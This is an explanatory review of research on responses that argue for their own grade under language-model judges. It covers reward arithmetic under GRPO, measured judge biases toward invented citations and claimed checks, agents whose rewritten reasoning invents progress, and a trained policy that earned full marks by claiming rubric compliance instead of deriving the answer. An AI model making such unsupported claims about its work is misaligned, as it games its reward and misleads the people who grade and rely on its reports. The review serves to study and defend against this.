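# Self-advocacy and claimed verification in responses graded by language-model judges

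## What is a response that argues for its own grade, and why would training reward it?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually finish the training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can score a sum by comparing it with the right answer, or a piece of code by running tests. No such test exists for a medical explanation or a business plan, so a second language model often grades the answer instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended reinforcement learning to medical and science questions in this way, basing the score on lists of written criteria.

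Self-advocacy is text in a response that serves to raise its grade but does none of the task. Papers also call it self-praise, self-certification or inflated self-assessment. For example, the sentence "I have verified this solution" adds nothing to a solution, but the grading model reads it along with the rest of the answer. If the sentence raises the grade even slightly, training strengthens it along with everything else in the response. Models do learn this habit in training. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model came to earn high rewards by claiming compliance instead of providing the required content.

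### The training loop

The model in training is the policy, and the model that grades it is the judge. In each round of training, the policy samples several responses to a prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues use eight, and Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use sixteen in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. The responses differ because sampling involves chance. The judge scores each one, and the algorithm then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. This repeats over thousands of prompts, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point.

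The whole response gets a single score, which doesn't show which sentences raised it. The update therefore raises the probability of every word in a winning response, including both the useful paragraph and the boast. Useful paragraphs change from prompt to prompt, but a boast can stay nearly the same, so small increases in its probability from many unrelated prompts can add up.

Judges differ in how much they write. Wang, Shi and colleagues instructed theirs to return true or false for each criterion, with no explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) use an output format with a "reason" field before each score from 1 to 5. A judge's rationale is the reasoning that precedes its verdict, whether it appears in the output or stays in a hidden thinking trace. A generative reward model is a judge that writes text before its verdict and whose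 verdict serves as the training reward. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using one for tasks that are hard to verify.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which the judge checks the response. Positive weights stand for things the answer should contain, negative weights for faults. In the version that Wang, Shi and colleagues use, the reward is

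$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and g_j is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the fault is present. A response that satisfies every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1, and one with severe faults can fall below zero.

One of their science prompts asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Three of its criteria require the response to state that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 (weight 10), to mention that the self-ionisation of water absorbs heat (9), and to note that a pH value should be reported with the temperature at which it was measured (4). Suppose these three were the whole rubric. A response that meets only the first two scores 19/23, or 0.83. If it then adds a sentence claiming that it has covered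 measurement and reporting thoroughly, and the judge accepts that sentence as meeting the third criterion, the score rises to 1.00.

The formula includes only whether the judge marks a criterion as met, not whether the response really meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verifier failure" for cases where the training judge, whose scores are the reward, credits criteria that reference judges reject. A reference judge is a separate and usually stronger model used only for auditing. The paper distinguishes verifier failure from a defect in the rubric itself, where even strong judges that follow the rubric favour responses that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall. Self-advocacy works mainly through verifier failure. The criterion may be sensible, but the judge credits it because the response claims to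 meet it.

### Four kinds of self-advocacy

These sentences come in four main kinds. The examples are invented, and each could end an answer to the pH question.

- An assertion that the answer is correct or good: "This explanation is accurate and leaves nothing out."
- An assertion that the response meets the request or the rubric: "Every part of the question now has a complete answer."
- A claim to have carried out a check: "I recalculated the pH at 50 °C and the figure holds."
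- An appeal to an authority: "Standard chemistry references confirm this account."

Wang, Shi and colleagues instruct a stricter judge to look for "unsupported self-certification", which is text asserting that a response is organised, correct, complete or long enough "instead of demonstrating" it. The label covers claims of both quality and compliance. Shan and Shao describe a similar behaviour, in which the policy repeats the rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without any safety reasoning.

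None of these sentences is objectionable in itself. A reader who knows the writer can give "I checked this twice" some weight, and a citation helps anyone who can look it up. The problem arises when a judge scores a response higher because it states that it is correct or complete (assertion bias), or because it cites a source or expert, regardless of whether the source exists or supports the point (authority bias). Researchers have measured both biases, and their sizes vary a good deal with the judge and the wording.

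### Checks shown, checks reported and checks invented

Claims of verification need more care than plain boasts, because a real check is worth something. For example, a response that gives the pH of pure water at 50 °C might include the calculation. The ion product of water at that temperature is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, the hydrogen-ion concentration is the square root of that, about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the pH is therefore about 6.63. Crediting this check is not bias, because the response shows every step and a judge can look for errors in each one.

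Another response contains only the sentence "I recalculated the pH at 50 °C and the figure holds." The policy may have done the calculation and left it out, or the report may be false, and the text is the same either way. Both cases are claimed verification, meaning a statement that a check, test, calculation or search took place, with nothing in the response to show it.

Current models often truthfully report work that the reader can't see, because many of them write a long hidden reasoning trace before the visible answer. When Weng and colleagues evaluated their trained policies, they removed this trace so that external judges graded only the text a user would see. This is a sensible way to measure the quality of an answer, but it means that the judges can see the same sentence whether the model did a calculation carefully in the trace or never did it.

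A judge that receives only the response cannot tell a true report from a false one. It needs either the records (the trace, the log of tool calls, the output of the test run) or the means to repeat the check. Weng and colleagues repeat the check for simple requirements, using small programs that count words and paragraphs and look for required phrases, so a response's claim that it keeps to 200 words does not affect that part of the score. Repeating a check shows whether the result holds, which is usually what the grade should depend on, but the judge needs the records to tell whether the policy did the work it described.

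Without either, a false report of a check earns the same reward as a true one and is easier for the policy to produce.

### Why a slight bias can be enough

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias that depends on features such as self-praise, and random noise. It defines reward hacking as training in which the bias keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Real differences in quality are much larger than a bias of a hundredth of a point, but whether such a small bias is harmless depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates.

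A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It dispenses with the separate model that older methods train to predict how well a response ought to score, and compares each response with the others in its group. As *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) sets out, the standard form computes an advantage for each response i,

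$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with r_i for its reward and the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the policy samples eight responses of equal quality, each worth 0.50. Two of them happen to contain a claim of verification, for which the judge adds 0.10. The mean is then 0.525 and the standard deviation 0.043. The two claimers are 0.075 above the mean, an advantage of +1.73, and the other six are 0.025 below it, which gives −0.58. (Software that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

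If the judge adds only 0.01, the claimers' lead over the mean shrinks to a tenth of its earlier size, and so does the standard deviation. The size of the bonus therefore cancels out, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. In a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so the higher response gets the same advantage however small its lead. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives the general rule that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total whenever the rewards are not all equal. A group of near-identical responses thus pushes the policy as hard as a group in which some are excellent and others useless. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which breaks the cancellation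 only once the differences between rewards are about as small as that constant.

If quality varies across the eight responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of who makes the claim, the claimers' average advantage falls to about +0.37. They still lead the mean by 0.075 on average, but the spread in the denominator is now about 0.205. A weak response with a claim will often score below a strong one without it. With a bonus of 0.01, the average advantage is only about +0.04, so the size of the bias matters again.

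| Group of eight, two with a claim | Bonus | Claimers' average advantage | Others' average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 0.10 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Equal quality | 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Quality varies (s.d. 0.2) | 0.10 | +0.37 | −0.12 |
| Quality varies (s.d. 0.2) | 0.01 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

Real judges' scores are noisy, so exact ties are less common than the table suggests, at least where the score is a fine-grained number. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, a 0.01 bonus would give the claimers a smaller average advantage, about +0.15. But noise averages out over many prompts because it favours a different response each time. A bias favours the same kind of response every time, so even one too small to detect in any single comparison can still affect what the model learns over a long training run.

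Rubric scores move in steps, so a claim seldom adds an even 0.01 to every score. It is more likely to raise the verdict on one criterion occasionally. When it does so for one response in an otherwise tied group of eight, that response receives an advantage of +2.65, whatever the criterion's weight, because the weight cancels. Training still rewards the claim far less if it succeeds once in a hundred times than if it succeeds half the time.

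Some developers leave out the division. Weng and colleagues subtract the group mean and multiply by a fixed 6, because they think rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 should not produce the same updates as 0, 0.5 and 1. In the tied group, this gives the claimers +0.45 for a bonus of 0.10 and +0.045 for a bonus of 0.01. In a diagnostic run, their policy improved faster without the division and reached a higher peak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without it when rewards are noisy and tightly clustered. Neither comparison measured self-advocacy, so only the arithmetic suggests that leaving out the division would curb it, and even then claims would still be rewarded.

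With the standard normalisation, then, a slight bias matters most in groups whose responses are otherwise tied, and training tends to produce such groups. Weng and colleagues phase out their overall quality score during a run because the responses to a prompt grow closer in quality and the score no longer separates them well. In one run by Wang, Shi and colleagues, in which claims of compliance had become frequent, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups after 600 steps. The rubric score in such a group contributes nothing to the policy update. If one of the eight responses left out its claim and lost a single criterion as a result, its advantage under the standard formula would be −2.65, and that of each of the other seven would be +0.38.

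## How far do assertions, cited authorities and claimed checks move a judge's score?

Training can reward a claim only if judges score a response higher for making it. Researchers can measure this without training anything, by adding a claim to a response and comparing an existing judge's verdicts with and without it. The effects range widely. Invented reports of progress led the judge GPT-4o to accept a further 27% of failed web tasks as successes, whereas a sentence about an expert's approval raised scores a little with some judges and lowered them with others.

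### How the tests work

The experimenter starts from a response of known quality, such as a mathematical solution with a planted error, and adds a claim without changing the solution. The judge then grades both versions. In some tests, the judge gives each response its own score or pass/fail verdict, as in the rubric-based training described above. In others, it compares two responses, one with the added claim, and picks the better one.

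Verdicts also vary by chance, because most judges sample their output just as a policy does. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, therefore gave each judge the unaltered comparison twice. Their consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. Their robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same once the experimenter has added the claim. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other and call the result the excess:

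$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

A claim's effect is the share of verdicts that adding it changes, minus the share that change when the judge repeats the same judgment without it. In Ye and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, for example, repeating the judgment changed 7.5% of verdicts and adding an invented citation changed 21.3%, a difference of 13.8 percentage points.

The excess is a count of changed verdicts and doesn't show their direction, so it matters which response carries the claim. If a judge favours citations, a citation on the worse response produces errors, while one on the better response only supports the right verdict. A judge that penalises citations makes errors when the better response has one. Ye and colleagues put their citations on the worse response. Lukassen and colleagues tried both positions, because a fake citation may lend authority or raise doubt.

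Extra text can also change a verdict even when it claims nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed string of innocuous padding to responses from LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. To isolate the effect of self-advocacy, a test would therefore need to compare a response containing the claim with the same response containing a neutral sentence of equal length. Most of the studies below use only the unaltered response for comparison, so part of the effect they measure may come from adding any text.

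### Invented references

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of authority bias. They added fake references to responses and had both people and language models judge them. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the references swayed both kinds of judge, and so did rich formatting.

Ye and colleagues adopted the method, using three kinds of invented source: books, web addresses and quotations from famous people. They took 150 questions from collections of preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected response. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a plausible citation to suit the response, including an author, year and page number for books. Six judges compared each pair with and without the citation. Subtracting the published rates gives the excess for each judge.

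| Judge | Verdicts changed on repetition | Verdicts changed with an invented citation | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 9.4% | 33.8% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 1.0 |

With only 150 questions, chance could account for the two smallest values. The subtraction is also approximate, because the repetition rate comes from the full set of 439 questions. The gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4-Turbo, two models from the same developer, is still far too large to be noise. With every judge, web addresses changed fewer verdicts than books or quotations did.

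Across the biases they tested, Ye and colleagues found larger effects on these preference questions than on factual questions in mathematics and science. They suggest that the two responses in a preference pair are often close in quality, so an irrelevant cue can more easily decide the verdict. GRPO's normalisation also turns a small bonus into a large advantage when the scores in a group are close, so the two effects would reinforce each other during training.

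These judges date from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The original data always showed the better response first, which made a judge that favours the first position look accurate, so they corrected this. They count an excess as bias only when it is clearly above five points. Overall, the 2026 language models were less biased than the typed decision models, and their verdicts hardly changed when the two responses swapped places.

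A label can also confer authority. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told judges where each response came from and then swapped the labels. Judges preferred responses labelled "human" to those labelled "LLM", and both to responses of unknown origin. They also preferred a response dated 2025 to one dated 1950. The evaluator supplied these labels, whereas a policy can make such claims only inside its own response.

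### When a citation makes a model doubt

The largest recent dataset on cited authority tests how models answer prompts rather than how they grade responses. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, collected 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, producing 220,564 prompts. Each claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline.

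Seven models responded to the prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and marked each response as a hallucination (false content stated as fact) or not. When a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, the hallucination rate rose in every model:

- Llama 3.1 8B: 22.3 points
- GPT 5.4 mini: 19.6 points
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 15.0 points
- Gemma 4 31B: 10.2 points
- Phi-4 Mini: 3.8 points
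- Gemma 3 4B: 3.7 points
- DeepSeek V3.2: 3.2 points

Real citations also raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models. The paper says every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its figures for Gemma 3 4B contradict this. That model hallucinated on 24% of true claims with fabricated citations and on 42% of false claims with no citation.

Khurana and colleagues interpret the rise as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. Simple deference would produce the opposite result, because a model that defers to citations should accept a true claim more readily when a source supports it. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the hallucination rate by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made almost no difference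 in DeepSeek V3.2. In the first three models, a citation therefore seems to make the model more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it is true. The yes-or-no label can't confirm this because it doesn't separate a denial of the claim from other errors in the response.

The prestige of the supposed journal made no consistent difference, and the placement of the source mattered more. Prompts that opened with the source were among the most disruptive in most models, and those that gave only a name and a year were the least disruptive in six of the seven models.

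How much of this carries over to grading is unknown. A judge applies criteria to a whole response, whereas these models received a single claim from a user. AuthorityBench does show that a citation can push models in opposite directions, so a study of judges needs to report the direction of the effect as well as its size.

### Assertions and other phrases in wrong solutions

There is the least evidence on the simplest kind of self-advocacy, a sentence such as "This answer is correct." A literature search found no test that adds only such a sentence to an otherwise identical response. In the closest test, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases to wrong solutions to mathematics problems (*Can You Trick the Grader?*).

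In one study, GPT-4o wrote solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, with deliberate errors in arithmetic, logic or notation. Human reviewers checked that each solution still had a coherent line of reasoning. Language-model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, first unaltered and then with a persuasive phrase added. The phrases used seven techniques, with five wordings for each.

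The paper gives its main results for four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique. Its highlighted averages include only the cases in which the score rose, so they make every technique look stronger than it was. The fourth column below averages the published changes over all 24 cases, and the last column averages them over the GPT-4o cases alone.

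| Technique | Cases with a higher score (of 24) | Average change in those cases | Average change in all cases | Average change with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the judge has supported such reasoning before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity: the effort deserves a fair return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity: the solution fits the judge's own values | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% | −0.1% |
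| Authority: an expert has validated the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery: the judge has the expertise to see its merit | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority: most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity: the solution has flaws but cost great effort | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% | −1.8% |

These are percentages of the original score. The average of 1.5% for authority is about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to one solution in twenty gaining one point.

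The authority phrase is the closest to a bare assertion. One of its wordings is "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly." This sentence implies that the answer is right, cites an expert and reports a check, so its small effect suggests that a bare assertion would not do much better with these judges, though only a direct test could show that.

The phrase citing the expert's approval raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by 4.6% on average, with increases on all six benchmarks, but lowered GPT-4o's scores on five of the six. Training with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge would therefore tend to reinforce the phrase, while training with GPT-4o would tend to remove it. Larger judges were not always more resistant. Among the 14 judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave inflated scores in more cases than the version with 8 billion.

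Combining techniques increased the effect. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as judge, authority and consistency together raised scores by 5.5% to 9.7%, depending on the benchmark. The increase exceeded the sum of the two separate effects on all six benchmarks. Nothing in training prevents a policy from making several claims in one response, so tests of single sentences may understate how much it could raise its score.

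The same Qwen judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Adding the expert's approval to one side raised its win rate from 36% to 41%. The other side's win rate fell from 41% to 40%, and ties fell from 23% to 19%. Most of the gain came from ties, which again suggests that claims matter most when responses are close.

A claim's position may affect a judge as much as its content. Ye and colleagues told the judge in its instructions that most people preferred the worse response. This changed GPT-4o's verdicts 13 percentage points more often than repetition did. Hwang and colleagues put the claimed majority in the solution instead, and GPT-4o lowered the solution's score. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. But a policy writes only the response, so a test that puts cues in the judge's instructions may overstate what the policy could gain from them.

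### Claimed progress in an agent's reasoning

The largest effects come from reports of work that never happened. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) working on websites. A judge that can process images receives the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages, and the reasoning the agent wrote before each action, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

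The study began with two agents on the same underlying model. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other to use confident language and treat any problem as minor. Over 50 tasks, they succeeded about equally often. But GLM-4.1V as judge overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points. Instructions about tone can also change what an agent does, so the main experiment held the actions fixed.

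For that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote only the reasoning in the records of 800 attempts, covering 659 tasks. In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring package from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. In the original reasoning, the agent intended to select 30 March, and the judge detected the wrong click and recorded a failure. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed this. The judge then recorded a success, although the click and the screenshots were the same.

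Two of the rewriting strategies changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident and competent or slow and careful. Three others added false or misleading content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary faults in the website, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts as successes. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o's rate was 29%. Invented progress raised it by 27 percentage points, and GPT-4o reversed 42% of its correct failure verdicts. The rise of up to 90% given in the paper's abstract appears to be a relative increase, not one in percentage points.

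Confident style raised the rate by 5 to 10 points, against 20 to 30 points for invented progress on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The same model wrote both kinds of text, so its fluency can hardly explain the difference. The careful style, which included visible self-checks but no false results, had the smallest effect of all the strategies. False statements that a step had succeeded moved the judges most.

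Stronger judges were less affected. Invented progress raised the false-positive rate by about 7.5 percentage points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 36 points for Pixtral-12B, a small open model. Even so, o4-mini's rate more than doubled from its original 6%. Accuracy on the original records was a poor predictor of the effect. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on those records (0.850 and 0.855 on a measure that combines precision and recall), but the effect on GPT-4o was more than three times as large.

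Misreading images explains at most part of the effect. When GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots instead, invented progress still raised its false-positive rate by 17.5 points.

The effect also persisted, though it was smaller, when the judge was told to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. This warning reduced the rise from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and only from 36 to 32 points for Pixtral-12B. Stronger resistance generally came with more rejections of genuine successes. Across judges, strong warnings or the removal of the reasoning lowered the share of real successes that they recognised by 10 to 20 points. According to the study, such measures mainly make a judge stricter, without much improving its ability to tell real progress from invented progress.

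The effect on ordinary responses could be larger than these figures suggest, because these judges had evidence that contradicted the claims, whereas a judge of a medical explanation usually can't check a sentence like "I recalculated the dose." It could also be smaller, because the rewriting changed the reasoning at every step of an attempt, which is much more than one sentence. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, since GPT-5 supplied them for 500 of the 800 attempts after agreeing perfectly with a single human annotator on a sample of 50 tasks.

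### Which claims move judges most

Comparisons are safest within one study, where the judges and the measure are the same. In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress had a larger effect than confident style. In Hwang and colleagues' test, an appeal to the judge's own past verdicts had a larger effect than an expert's approval. Ranking effects across studies is rougher, because one study counts failures accepted as successes, another counts changed preferences, and a third averages scores.

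| Rank | Kind of claim | Source | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps or progress that did not happen | *Gaming the Judge* | 20 to 30 points more failures accepted by GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V; about 7.5 points by o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 2 | An invented reference | Ye and colleagues | 1 to 24 points more comparisons changed, judges of 2024 |
| 3 | A confident manner, with no new claim | *Gaming the Judge* | 5 to 10 points more failures accepted |
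| 4 | An expert's approval, in one sentence | Hwang and colleagues | Average score change from −1.0% with GPT-4o to +4.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Unranked | A bare assertion of correctness | None found | Not measured |

The first-place ranking is fairly certain for judges that heavily trust an agent's account, such as GPT-4o. Second and third place could easily be reversed, since their ranges overlap and the figures for references come from 2024 judges. A bare assertion probably belongs near the bottom, because it gives a judge even less evidence than an expert's approval does.

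## Do policies pick up self-advocacy during training without being told to?

In the tests described so far, experimenters wrote the claims and inserted them into responses. In training, the policy has to produce a claim by chance before the reward can reinforce it. The clearest evidence of this comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues, who prepared the same kind of model in two ways and trained both versions against the same judge. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of one policy's responses as claiming correctness or referring to the rubric, and 1.7% of the other's. Neither policy was told to write such phrases. However, the policy with the high rate had first learned from answers written to maximise the score, which complicates the conclusion.

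### How the two policies learned before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes little progress if the policy rarely produces a good response to reinforce, so developers often first train the policy on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. In both methods that Wang, Shi and colleagues compared, the teacher receives the rubric for each question, while the policy receives only the question. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters for the policy and 32 billion for the teacher.

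One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The teacher was given the rubric and its weights, and told to maximise the total score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. It wrote four answers to each question, and the policy learned to imitate them.

The other method is on-policy distillation. Here the policy writes its own response, and at each position the teacher gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

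$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where x is the question, r the rubric, y_{<t} the policy's text before position t, p_T the teacher's probability and p_θ the policy's. The inner sum covers the 256 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. The loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to a token that the teacher favours. The rubric appears only on the teacher's side, so the policy learns about it indirectly, through the teacher's preferences.

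After either preparation, the policy went through reinforcement learning using GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The comparison of claims uses RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions. Its rubrics contain only positive criteria, so a false claim of compliance can gain credit and no criterion deducts credit for it.

### What the policies wrote after 600 steps

Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the responses for mentions of the rubric and for statements about a response's own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. These became increasingly common in the imitation-trained policy's responses during reinforcement learning. At step 600, the search flagged 3,082 of the policy's 4,096 responses.

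One question asks for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature) when occupied states must lie a minimum distance apart. A real answer has to work out which arrangements this condition allows and sum over them. In the published excerpt, the imitation-trained policy only describes such an answer, with the count of arrangements first, then the partition function (the sum over all states), and then the final distribution. It adds that the answer is at least 7,000 words long, that each section is clearly labeled, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this response 1.000, the highest possible score.

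The distilled policy wrote out the sum, stated the condition on the spacing and gave a formula for the probability of each arrangement. It scored 0.648.

The claim about length is almost certainly false. The paper's default settings limit the judge's context to 8,192 tokens, and 7,000 words of English normally take more than that. The evidence against this claim was in the judge's context, but the judge still gave the response full marks.

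To measure how much such claims contributed to the scores, Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged responses again. This time they instructed it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. Unflagged responses kept their original scores.

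The imitation-trained policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all the fall came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the average to 0.422 before the check on quotations. The loss is about 0.57 per response when spread over the flagged responses alone. The distilled policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

The table also includes scores from GPT-4o-mini, which graded both policies' answers to separate test questions and had its own instructions not to reward empty claims.

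| Measure on RubricHub Science | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged at step 600 | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score from the training judge | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| The same, after regrading the flagged responses | 0.404 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o-mini, test questions, 3-billion policy | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o-mini, test questions, 7-billion policy | 0.815 | 0.829 |

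### What happens to learning when every response gets full marks

In 41.2% of groups, all eight of the imitation-trained policy's responses received full rubric credit, so the rubric score had no effect on the update. In these groups, the rubric score gave a response with a real derivation no advantage over one that only described a derivation. Other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for overlong responses, could still distinguish between the responses, but the length penalty doesn't depend on whether the derivation is there.

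When scores tie on these questions, training neither reinforces the claims nor discourages them. Breaking the tie can make matters worse. Suppose one response in such a group contains a real but imperfect derivation and scores 0.648, while seven empty descriptions each score 1.000. The derivation then gets a strongly negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely.

Full marks for a whole group don't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge, since a policy that answers every question well would receive them too. Wang, Shi and colleagues give no comparable share for the distilled policy, whose average score was higher. High training rewards are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from their training judges both in runs where a stronger reference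 judge also showed improvement and in runs where it showed severe reward hacking.

### How much of the fall in score came from the claims?

Besides changing how the judge treated claims, the regrading may have taken credit away from honest answers. For instance, a judge that must quote supporting text may reject a required point that follows from several passages because no single quotation shows it. To separate the two effects, one would also apply the strict instructions to ordinary responses and measure how far their scores fall.

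The distilled policy hardly serves as such a control, because the judge regraded only flagged responses and 98.3% of this policy's scores therefore could not change. Even if every flagged response had fallen from 1 to 0, the average would have dropped by only 0.017. The change from 0.894 to 0.889 is small mainly because the search flagged so few responses, and it provides very little evidence about how the judge grades ordinary responses under the strict instructions.

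The few distilled responses that the judge regraded lost about 0.3 each, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The imitation-trained policy's flagged responses lost roughly twice as much. These distilled responses may also have contained empty claims, or the strict instructions may lower any response's score. If strictness alone caused the 0.3 loss, empty claims would explain only about half of the loss in the imitation-trained policy's flagged responses.

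Phrase matching misses claims in unusual wording, so the true rates could be above 1.7% for the distilled policy and 75.2% for the other. It also flags good answers that end with a sentence about their own correctness. These answers can keep their credit on regrading, so a flagged response contains a claim but isn't necessarily empty otherwise.

The scores from GPT-4o-mini give a much milder picture. Under this judge, the imitation-trained policies scored 0.682 and 0.815, well above 0.404 and not far behind the distilled policies. Several differences could explain this:

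- GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 500 test questions, whereas the regraded responses came from training.
- It graded every response, including those without suspicious phrases.
- Its instructions were cautious. It could remove credit only when it was highly confident that a response clearly substituted the appearance of compliance for substance, and a boast was not to cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response.
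- The two measurements may not concern the same model. The paper doesn't say which policy produced the responses at step 600. Its default settings for reinforcement learning are for the 3-billion model, while a related comparison of judges uses the 7-billion model.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for how often the claims appear than for how much the answers got worse. The imitation-trained policy trails the distilled one by 0.485 after the regrading, but by only 0.053 and 0.014 under GPT-4o-mini. Reinforcement learning also seems to have added some real content. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for the imitation-trained policies from 0.606 to 0.682 for the smaller model and from 0.682 to 0.815 for the larger one. Some of this increase could still come from claims, since a cautious judge can miss them.

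### Did the fine-tuning answers plant the habit?

GRPO can reinforce only what a policy already sometimes produces. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the teacher, which was told to maximise its score, may have added claims of compliance to otherwise substantive answers. The policy would then have learned to make these claims during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning would have made them more frequent because the judge accepted them as evidence.

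The derivation response offers some evidence for this account. It includes a claim to meet the rubric criteria, although the policy never saw a rubric and a science question alone gives little reason to mention one. The teacher did see the rubric, and some of its answers may have mentioned it despite instructions not to. Counting such phrases in the teacher's answers would be a simple test of this explanation, but the paper doesn't report a count.

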